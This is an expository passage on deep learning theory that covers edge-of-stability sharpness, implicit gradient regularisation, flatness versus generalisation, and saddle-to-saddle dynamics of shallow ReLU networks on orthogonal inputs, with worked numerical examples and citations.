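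The two-weight model ended with sharpness far below its limit of 2/η, which is not what happens at the edge of stability. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that simple problems such as matrix factorisation often end with a large gap, whereas deep networks end just below the limit. They constructed a simple function on which gradient descent does end close to the limit, and proved why this happens from starting points within a large local region. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) develops the theory further.

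With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness typically falls again late in training. With random batches, sharpness does not settle at 2/η, but it still depends strongly on step size and batch size.

### Stable functions of shallow ReLU networks

The stability limit also restricts the functions a network can learn. Mulayoff and colleagues showed this for shallow ReLU networks in 2021, according to *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023).

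A simple version of the argument uses one input and the network f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼσ(wⱼx + bⱼ), again with the loss averaged over the examples. At a zero-loss point, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the average output gradient. Suppose neuron j is active on a fraction pⱼ of the inputs, and let mⱼ be the average distance of the inputs beyond its breakpoint, counting inactive inputs as zero. The average derivatives with respect to bⱼ and vⱼ have sizes |vⱼ|pⱼ and |wⱼ|mⱼ. Their squares add up to at least 2|vⱼwⱼ|pⱼmⱼ, so a solution with sharpness at most 2/η satisfies

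Σⱼ |vⱼwⱼ| pⱼmⱼ ≤ 1/η.

Here |vⱼwⱼ| is the change in slope at the neuron's breakpoint. The condition therefore limits a weighted sum of these changes, so a larger step size requires a smoother function. For inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], the slope can change by at most 8/η at x = 0, but by up to 1,000/η at x = 0.8, where a neuron can be active on few inputs. The condition does not limit slope changes at breakpoints outside the data.

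The stability condition rules out some solutions but, unlike the curvature penalty in the linearised regime, does not select a single one. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* extends the analysis to networks with several inputs and proves that some functions violate the condition at every positive step size.

### Implicit gradient regularisation

Finite steps can change the solution even when they are small enough to be stable. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared one gradient descent step with gradient flow over a time η. The step moves the weights by −η∇L, while the flow moves them by

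−η∇L + (η²/2)∇²L∇L

plus terms of order η³. Since ∇²L∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², adding a suitable penalty to the loss cancels the difference. Gradient descent therefore follows the gradient flow of

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

more closely than that of L. The penalty favours paths along which the loss is less steep.

In the two-weight model, ‖∇L‖² = (uv − 1)²(u² + v²), so for a given product uv, the penalty is larger when the weights are less balanced. The preference for balanced weights also follows from the exact formula for u² − v², with ε = 0. Starting from (3, 2), gradient flow keeps this difference at 5 and ends near (2.28, 0.44), where the sharpness is 5.39. One step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 reduces the difference to 3.75 and reaches the solution (2, ½), where the sharpness is 4.25. With η = 0.01, the difference falls to about 4.93 by the time gradient descent converges.

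Unlike the effect of label noise, this effect stops at zero loss, because the gradient and the penalty both vanish there. It also doesn't help training escape local minima, since every local minimum of L is a local minimum of the modified loss. The approximation holds for moderate step sizes and cannot describe the growing oscillations beyond the stability limit.

### Flatness and generalisation

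Several results connect these biases to better predictions on new data. Barrett and Dherin trained networks on handwritten digits and found that larger step sizes led to flatter solutions and higher test accuracy when the networks were compared at their highest test accuracy instead of at the end of training. Adding the gradient penalty explicitly also improved a residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the benefit of larger steps does not come only from faster training. For diagonal linear networks with sparse true weights, Li and colleagues proved that the drift towards flatter solutions reduces the number of training examples needed.

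However, flatness cannot determine generalisation by itself, because it depends on how the weights represent a function. If the model is f(x) = uvx, the solutions (u, v) = (4, ¼) and (1, 1) make the same prediction for every input, but the first is about eight times as sharp. Shifting scale from one layer of a ReLU network to the next can also change the sharpness without changing the function.

Even when zero-loss solutions represent different functions, the flattest may be the wrong one. In the diagonal network with input (2, 1), label noise selects the weights (0, 5), where the smallest possible sharpness is 20, compared with 40 for (2.5, 0). If the true weights are (2.5, 0), the flatter solution predicts worse on every new input that is not a multiple of (2, 1).

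A classifier can also become flatter just by becoming more confident. With the logistic loss, the second derivative with respect to the output is about 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights by 5 can therefore reduce the sharpness by a factor of about 2,300 without changing any predicted label. Cohen and colleagues attribute the fall in sharpness late in cross-entropy training to this growth in the margins.

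Large steps are not always necessary for good generalisation. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained with small steps generalised equally well but needed longer training. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation. Flatness may help in particular models and training setups, but flatness alone does not reliably predict performance on new data.

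### Estimating a regulariser from gradients

When no formula for a regulariser is available, researchers can try to estimate it from a trained network. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that the final weights minimise L + R, although training used only L, so ∇R = −∇L at those weights. They then fit the coefficients of a chosen family of penalties to bring ∇R as close as possible to −∇L. A second version compares the weight updates during training with those expected without the regularisation.

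The first version works only where the training loss has a nonzero gradient. At an exact zero-loss solution, ∇L = 0, so the fitted coefficient of a penalty such as λ‖θ‖² is zero even if training favoured small weights. The method therefore estimates a penalty that could replace some part of the training procedure, not a function R that ranks the points of the zero-loss set.

Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on networks with known regularisation. In ReLU networks trained with explicit ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties, it recovered intermediate penalty strengths accurately. It did worse for very weak penalties, which left little signal, and for strong ones, which pushed many weights so close to zero that the two penalties were hard to tell apart. It also recovered the coefficient η/4 of implicit gradient regularisation.

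Another test used linear regression with ten weights, where stopping training early has the same effect as a known quadratic penalty. The penalty's matrix has 55 unknown entries, but one trained model gives only ten equations. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the matrix by combining models trained on ten datasets. With one model, they fitted a diagonal matrix, which differed from the true one, but training with it as the penalty produced exactly the same weights as stopping early.

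They then studied dropout, which randomly switches off hidden neurons during training, in 480 classifiers of handwritten digits. They fitted the penalty λ‖θ‖² because theory for linear models connects dropout to such penalties. In narrower networks, the estimated λ rose at high dropout rates, but the penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient.

Ten of the networks were retrained from the same initial weights to test whether the penalty could replace dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.86% without it, and 97.85% with the fitted penalty instead, so the penalty reproduced none of dropout's benefit in this test.

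A close gradient match would not have proved that the penalty was correct either. Suppose the two-weight model ends at (0.9, 0.9), where ∇L = (−0.171, −0.171). The penalties 0.095(u² + v²) and 0.171(|u| + |v|) both have gradient (0.171, 0.171) there, so each exactly cancels ∇L. The point is also a local minimum of the loss with either penalty added. Retraining from nearby weights would therefore reach the same point with both penalties, and could not show which, if either, was correct. Telling them apart requires solutions from different data or training conditions where their gradients differ.

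## Why is it hard to follow training from start to finish?

When a ReLU network is trained with the squared loss, its solution usually depends on the whole path of training, and the equations that describe this path change along the way. If the weights start small, the path also passes close to saddle points, where tiny differences can have large effects. Researchers have still followed the path from start to finish for two-layer networks on orthogonal inputs.

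### Activation switching

While a single ReLU neuron's activation pattern stays fixed, gradient descent is linear regression on the active examples. Lai and colleagues prove that if the pattern never changes after some time t₀, and the steps are small enough, training ends at the weight vector nearest to w(t₀) that fits the active examples. To use this result, we have to know the final pattern and the weights at t₀, and both depend on the training before t₀.

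Checking every pattern is impractical. For 100 inputs in general position, a neuron without a bias has about 3.8 × 10¹² possible patterns in 10 dimensions and 2.8 × 10²⁰ in 20 dimensions, and each neuron in a network has its own pattern.

Switching also makes the order of updates matter. Suppose a neuron starts at w = (1, 1), and each update moves the weights along the gradient for one example until the neuron fits that example. Example A has input (2, 1) and label 0, and example B has input (1, 0) and label 3. If B comes first, the weights move to (3, 1), and alternating updates then converge to (3, −6), which fits both examples. If A comes first, the weights move to (−0.2, 0.4), where the neuron is inactive on B and outputs 0 instead of 3. The weights never move again, because the gradient on B is zero and the neuron already fits A. A linear model would converge to (3, −6) in either order.

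Convergence to zero loss therefore needs its own proof, and for ReLU networks that proof usually has to track the activation patterns too.

### Saddle points near a small start

Small initial weights encourage feature learning, but they start training near a saddle point at zero, where small differences in the starting point can change the path. The model f = uv with label 1 shows this. Under gradient flow, u + v never changes sign, so training from (u, v) = (10, −9) × 10⁻⁷ leads to about (1, 1), while training from (9, −10) × 10⁻⁷ leads to about (−1, −1). Both solutions compute the same function in this model, but flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights generally changes the function it computes.

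Small differences in growth rate matter as well, as they did in matrix factorisation.

These effects make approximations hard to control. Training with initialisation scale λ takes time of order log(1/λ) to leave the saddle. Over a time of log(1/λ), an error that grows at rate 1 increases by a factor of 1/λ, which is a million when λ = 10⁻⁶. The usual convergence argument also fails. It requires ‖∇L‖² ≥ cL for some c > 0, which makes the loss shrink exponentially, but no such c exists at a saddle because the gradient is zero there and the loss is not.

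### A solved case: orthogonal inputs

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, followed training from start to finish for the network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x) with orthogonal inputs of length 1. They proved that gradient flow converges to zero loss if the initial weights are small enough. As the initial scale λ goes to zero, the weights reached at the end of training approach a zero-loss solution with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. The function given by that solution therefore also has the smallest variation norm of any zero-loss solution.

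The hidden weights start as Gaussians of scale λ, and each output weight starts at ±‖wⱼ‖. By balancedness, |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖ at all times and aⱼ keeps its sign sⱼ, so only the hidden weights need to be followed. Let rₖ be the residual on example k, and let Dⱼ be the sum of rₖxₖ/n over the examples on which neuron j is active. If ŵⱼ is the neuron's direction, gradient flow gives

d log‖wⱼ‖/dt = sⱼ Dⱼ·ŵⱼ and dŵⱼ/dt = sⱼ (Dⱼ − (Dⱼ·ŵⱼ)ŵⱼ).

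A neuron's norm affects its own direction only through the residuals. A tiny neuron therefore turns as quickly as a large one, but takes time of order log(1/λ) to reach a noticeable size.

In the alignment phase, all the neurons are still tiny, so the residuals equal the labels. Because the inputs are orthogonal, only example k can change wⱼ·xₖ. For a neuron with a positive output weight, this product rises if the label is positive. If the label is negative, it falls until the neuron switches off on that example, and nothing can switch the neuron on again. A positive neuron that starts active on every positive example therefore turns towards

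D₊ = (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ, summed over the positive labels.

Similarly, a negative neuron that starts active on every negative example turns towards −D₋, where D₋ is the same sum over the negative labels.

The norms then grow. Suppose ‖D₊‖ is larger than ‖D₋‖, and let u be the total squared norm of the neurons aligned with D₊. It follows the logistic equation

du/dt ≈ 2‖D₊‖ u (1 − u/(n‖D₊‖)),

so u levels off at n‖D₊‖ after a time of about log(1/λ)/‖D₊‖. The components of D₊ are proportional to the labels, so the network fits all the positive labels together.

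At this point the negative neurons are still tiny, and the weights are close to a second saddle. The weights stay near it until about time log(1/λ)/‖D₋‖, when the negative neurons become large enough to fit the negative labels. The weights are then near a minimum-norm solution, where ‖∇L‖² ≥ ‖D₋‖L, so the standard argument now applies and the loss shrinks exponentially.

For example, take three inputs with labels 3, 4 and −2, and let λ = 10⁻⁶. Then ‖D₊‖ = 5/3 and ‖D₋‖ = 2/3, so the network fits the positive labels at about t = 8.3 and the negative one at about t = 20.7. With zₖ = x·xₖ, the limiting function is

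f(x) = σ(3z₁ + 4z₂) − σ(2z₃).

The trained network's squared weights add up to 14, compared with 18 for a network that uses a separate neuron for each example. On the new input x₁ − x₂, the trained network predicts 0 and the other predicts 3.

Boursier and colleagues also ran gradient descent with 60 neurons on two one-dimensional inputs, −0.5 labelled −1 and 2 labelled 1. Adding a constant coordinate for the bias makes these inputs orthogonal. The weights left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000, a ratio close to the predicted value of ‖D₊‖/‖D₋‖ = 2. A straight line of slope 0.8 fits both points, but the minimum-norm function follows this line only between them and has slope 0.4 outside. Its variation norm is about 1.34, compared with 2 for the straight line.

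### What each assumption does

| Assumption | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal inputs | Each example changes only its own w·x, and neurons keep their direction as they grow |
| Very small λ | The residuals stay close to the labels while the neurons turn |
| Balanced start | The hidden weights determine the output weights |
| Unequal sums of squared positive and negative labels | The network fits the two signs at different times |
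| A neuron of the right sign active on every positive example, and another on every negative one | One direction fits all the labels of each sign, giving the minimum norm |

Two of these assumptions are minor. Boursier and colleagues expect the proof to extend to nearly balanced initializations, and the condition on the labels excludes only exact coincidences.

The condition on initial activations is much harder to satisfy. The probability that a random neuron has the right output sign and is active on all n₊ positive examples is 2^(−n₊−1). For 20 positive examples, this is about one in two million, so the required width grows exponentially with the number of examples. The scale λ must also be exponentially small in n.

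Orthogonality is the main restriction. The proof still holds when inner products are of order λ, but when they are larger, a neuron can turn while it grows, so alignment and growth no longer happen in separate phases.

The ReLU adds a further difficulty because its derivative jumps at zero, so the usual theorem that a differential equation has exactly one solution does not apply. Boursier and colleagues therefore proved their result for every gradient flow that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0. With orthogonal inputs, other fixed choices of that slope do not guarantee a solution for all time.

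### Narrower networks and incremental learning

A much smaller width is enough to fit the data. Each example needs at least one neuron that starts active on it and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets both requirements with probability ¼, so for 1,000 examples, 41 neurons cover them all with probability above 99%. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* had already proved that a width of order log n leads to zero loss, but did not identify the solution.

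*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) follows the whole training path for such networks. As λ goes to zero, training becomes a sequence of jumps between saddles, and each jump activates one neuron. In this incremental learning, the loss stays almost constant for long periods and drops sharply when a neuron activates and fits its examples.

We can predict the jumps by writing each neuron's norm as λᵖ and measuring time in units of log(1/λ). The exponent p starts at 1 and falls at the rate ‖Dⱼ‖, where Dⱼ now includes only the unfitted examples that the neuron can help to fit. The first neuron to reach p = 0 activates and fits all the examples in its Dⱼ. The other neurons then turn towards the examples that are still unfitted, but keep their earlier growth.

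Suppose three orthogonal inputs have labels 3, 4 and 1. Neuron A is active on the first two, neuron B is active on the last two, and both have positive output weights. A's exponent falls at the rate 5/3 and reaches zero at time 0.6, when B's exponent is still about 0.18. A then fits the first two examples, so only the third still drives B. B's exponent now falls at the rate 1/3 and reaches zero at about time 1.13. The network ends as σ(3z₁ + 4z₂) + σ(z₃), with squared weights adding up to 12. The smallest sum that fits the labels is 10.2, achieved by σ(3z₁ + 4z₂ + z₃), but no neuron starts active on all three examples.

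If the third label is above 3, B activates first, and the limit becomes σ(3z₁) + σ(4z₂ + y₃z₃). So the prediction on x₁ − x₂ jumps from 0 to 3 as the label passes 3. This jump is sharp only in the limit of small λ. Even with the original labels and λ = 10⁻⁶, B's norm is about 0.09 when A activates, so the two stages overlap.

Town and colleagues tested the procedure on 64 orthogonal examples with six neurons, and the loss dropped at the predicted times. The procedure needs only the labels and the initial activation pattern and signs, so it predicts the limit without training. Like greedy low-rank learning for matrices, it describes the solution by the steps that lead to it instead of by a regulariser R.

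The procedure also bounds the norm. Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels have its sign. For N positive labels of size 1, the neurons contribute roughly √(N/2) + √(N/4) + …, or about 2.4√N, to half the sum of squared weights. A single neuron fitting all N labels would contribute √N, and N separate neurons would contribute N. The theorem of Town and colleagues has a constant of 5 and holds with high probability if the width is not too large. When the labels have similar sizes, the solution's norm is therefore within a constant factor of the minimum.

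The paper cites an earlier proof that networks much narrower than 2ⁿ usually do not reach the exact minimum. Its own bound does not show how the norm falls as the width increases towards 2ⁿ.

### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Random inputs in very high dimension are nearly orthogonal, but each example still slightly affects the others. Lai and colleagues control these interactions for one neuron with two sets of variables. The primal variables βᵢ = w·xᵢ determine which examples are active. The dual variables αᵢ are the coefficients in w = Σ αᵢxᵢ. For a neuron with a fixed output weight of 1, a gradient step changes αᵢ to

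αᵢ + η(yᵢ − βᵢ) if βᵢ > 0,

and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

Let S be the sum of the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, which is also the average squared length of an input. In high dimension, βᵢ is close to Sαᵢ because the other examples contribute little. Lai and colleagues initialize the neuron so that βᵢ is small and positive for every example. The first step increases αᵢ for examples with positive labels, which keeps them active. For an example with a negative label, it makes αᵢ negative enough that the example becomes inactive and αᵢ stops changing. They prove that the interactions between examples are too weak to reverse either change. The activation pattern is therefore fixed after one step, and the rest of training is linear regression on the positively labeled examples.

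The distance from the minimum-norm solution comes from the frozen coefficients. Each example with a negative label leaves a component of about ηyⱼxⱼ in w, much as the third example did in Vardi and Shamir's counterexample. The theorem uses a step size η of order 1/S, so each component has length of order |yⱼ|/√S. The components are nearly perpendicular, so n₋ of them add up to a distance of order √(n₋/S). Lai and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this order.

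This distance shrinks as S grows, but so does the norm of the minimum-norm solution, which is of order √(n₊/S). With 50 labels of 1, 50 of −1, S = 10⁶ and η = 1/(2S), the minimum norm is about 0.007 and the distance about 0.0035, so the two solutions are close in absolute terms but not relative to their size. Much of this gap comes from the finite first step. With orthogonal inputs and infinitely small steps, an example with a negative label would switch off as soon as w·x reached zero, leaving no extra component.

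For inputs with independent coordinates of equal variance, the theorem requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as n². The positive start also matters, because in simulations with random starts, positive examples that began inactive stayed inactive, so training reached only a local minimum. Lai and colleagues prove similar results for one positive and one negative neuron, but their extension to more neurons requires a special start in which different groups of neurons are active on different examples.

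### When early alignment prevents a good fit

Boursier and Flammarion analysed the alignment phase for general data in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (2024). For the squared loss, let D(w) be the average of yₖxₖ over the training set, counting only examples on which w is active. While the network's output is close to zero, neurons with positive output weights turn towards local maxima of w·D(w) on the unit sphere, and those with negative output weights turn towards local minima. Each activation pattern allows at most one such direction, and there are often far fewer directions than patterns. The theorem requires a small initialisation scale, but the required scale does not depend on the width.

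This alignment makes the network simpler but can remove neurons that the network needs later. Boursier and Flammarion prove that on one simple dataset, training from small initial weights converges to a stationary point with positive loss, even with infinitely many neurons.

This happens, for example, with inputs −½, 0 and ½ and labels 2, 1 and 2. With a constant coordinate for the bias, the inputs become (−½, 1), (0, 1) and (½, 1), and every pair has a positive inner product. When the initial weights are very small, any positive neuron that is active on one example soon becomes active on all three, while the negative neurons switch off. The network is then linear on the training inputs, so it converges to the least-squares fit, which is the constant 5/3. The function 1 + 2|x| fits the labels exactly and needs only three neurons, but training doesn't reach it because no active neuron still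 has a kink between the inputs.

Chizat and Bach's global convergence theorem does not apply here because it requires a continuous gradient, and ReLU's gradient is discontinuous. With ReLU, early alignment can leave whole ranges of directions without any neurons.

### Deeper networks and attention

For deeper nonlinear networks, theory mostly describes how training leaves the first saddle. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies fully connected networks with smooth activations such as tanh. When the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at scale 1, the time to leave the saddle depends on r, and the total depth changes only constant factors.

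| Small layers, r | Escape time grows like | Increase when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | none |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 1/ε | 10 times |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 100 times |

Training with smooth activations does not exactly conserve the difference between squared layer norms. Rawal and DeWeese show that this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), which is zero for ReLU away from its kink. For tanh it is about −2z³/3 near zero, so the layers stay almost balanced while their inputs are small. Rawal and DeWeese can therefore reduce the whole network to the growth of a single signal in their proof.

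During this first escape, a network with one output learns a single linear direction, even if the target combines several nonlinear features. The theory also applies only when the average of yx is non-zero, which rules out the earlier target y = x₁² − x₂².

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds a bias towards low-rank weights in the first escape from a saddle. It notes that experiments with deep ReLU networks had already shown several plateaus in a row, but earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on their equivalence to linear ones.

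For attention, *Focus and Dilution* (2026) approximates training near each saddle by a linear system, which stays accurate for a time of order log(1/ε), where ε is the initialization scale. In the first stage of its simplified model, two of the weight matrices quickly approach rank 1. The query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores, stay at scale ε because the linear part of their equation vanishes at zero. The model therefore begins to learn before its attention pattern changes much.

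### Computational hardness

Finding the best squared-loss fit for even a single ReLU neuron is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the size of the data. If we know which examples activate the neuron, finding the best weights is a convex problem, but the number of possible activation patterns grows exponentially when the dimension increases along with the number of examples.

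A single neuron is easy to fit if a zero-loss solution exists, because the conditions w·x = y for positive labels and w·x ≤ 0 for zero labels form a linear program. For any fixed number of neurons greater than one, fitting the network is NP-hard, even if some network of that size fits the data perfectly.

If P ≠ NP, gradient descent cannot find the best fit for every dataset in a polynomial number of steps. Any theorem that guarantees fast convergence to a global minimum must restrict the data, the starting weights or the size of the network. Under the same assumption, if minimising a regulariser R over the zero-loss set is NP-hard, training cannot always reach that minimum quickly.

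These hardness results concern the worst case, and typical cases may be easier. The proofs use specially constructed datasets. For the orthogonal examples above, the minimum-norm solution can be written explicitly. The results also don't cover very wide networks, because with enough neurons it is easy to construct weights that fit any set of distinct inputs.

Describing where gradient descent ends is also a different problem from finding the best fit. In the three-point example, training fails to reach zero loss, but it converges to the least-squares line. The solution that training finds may have a simple description even when hardness results rule out some guarantees about its quality.
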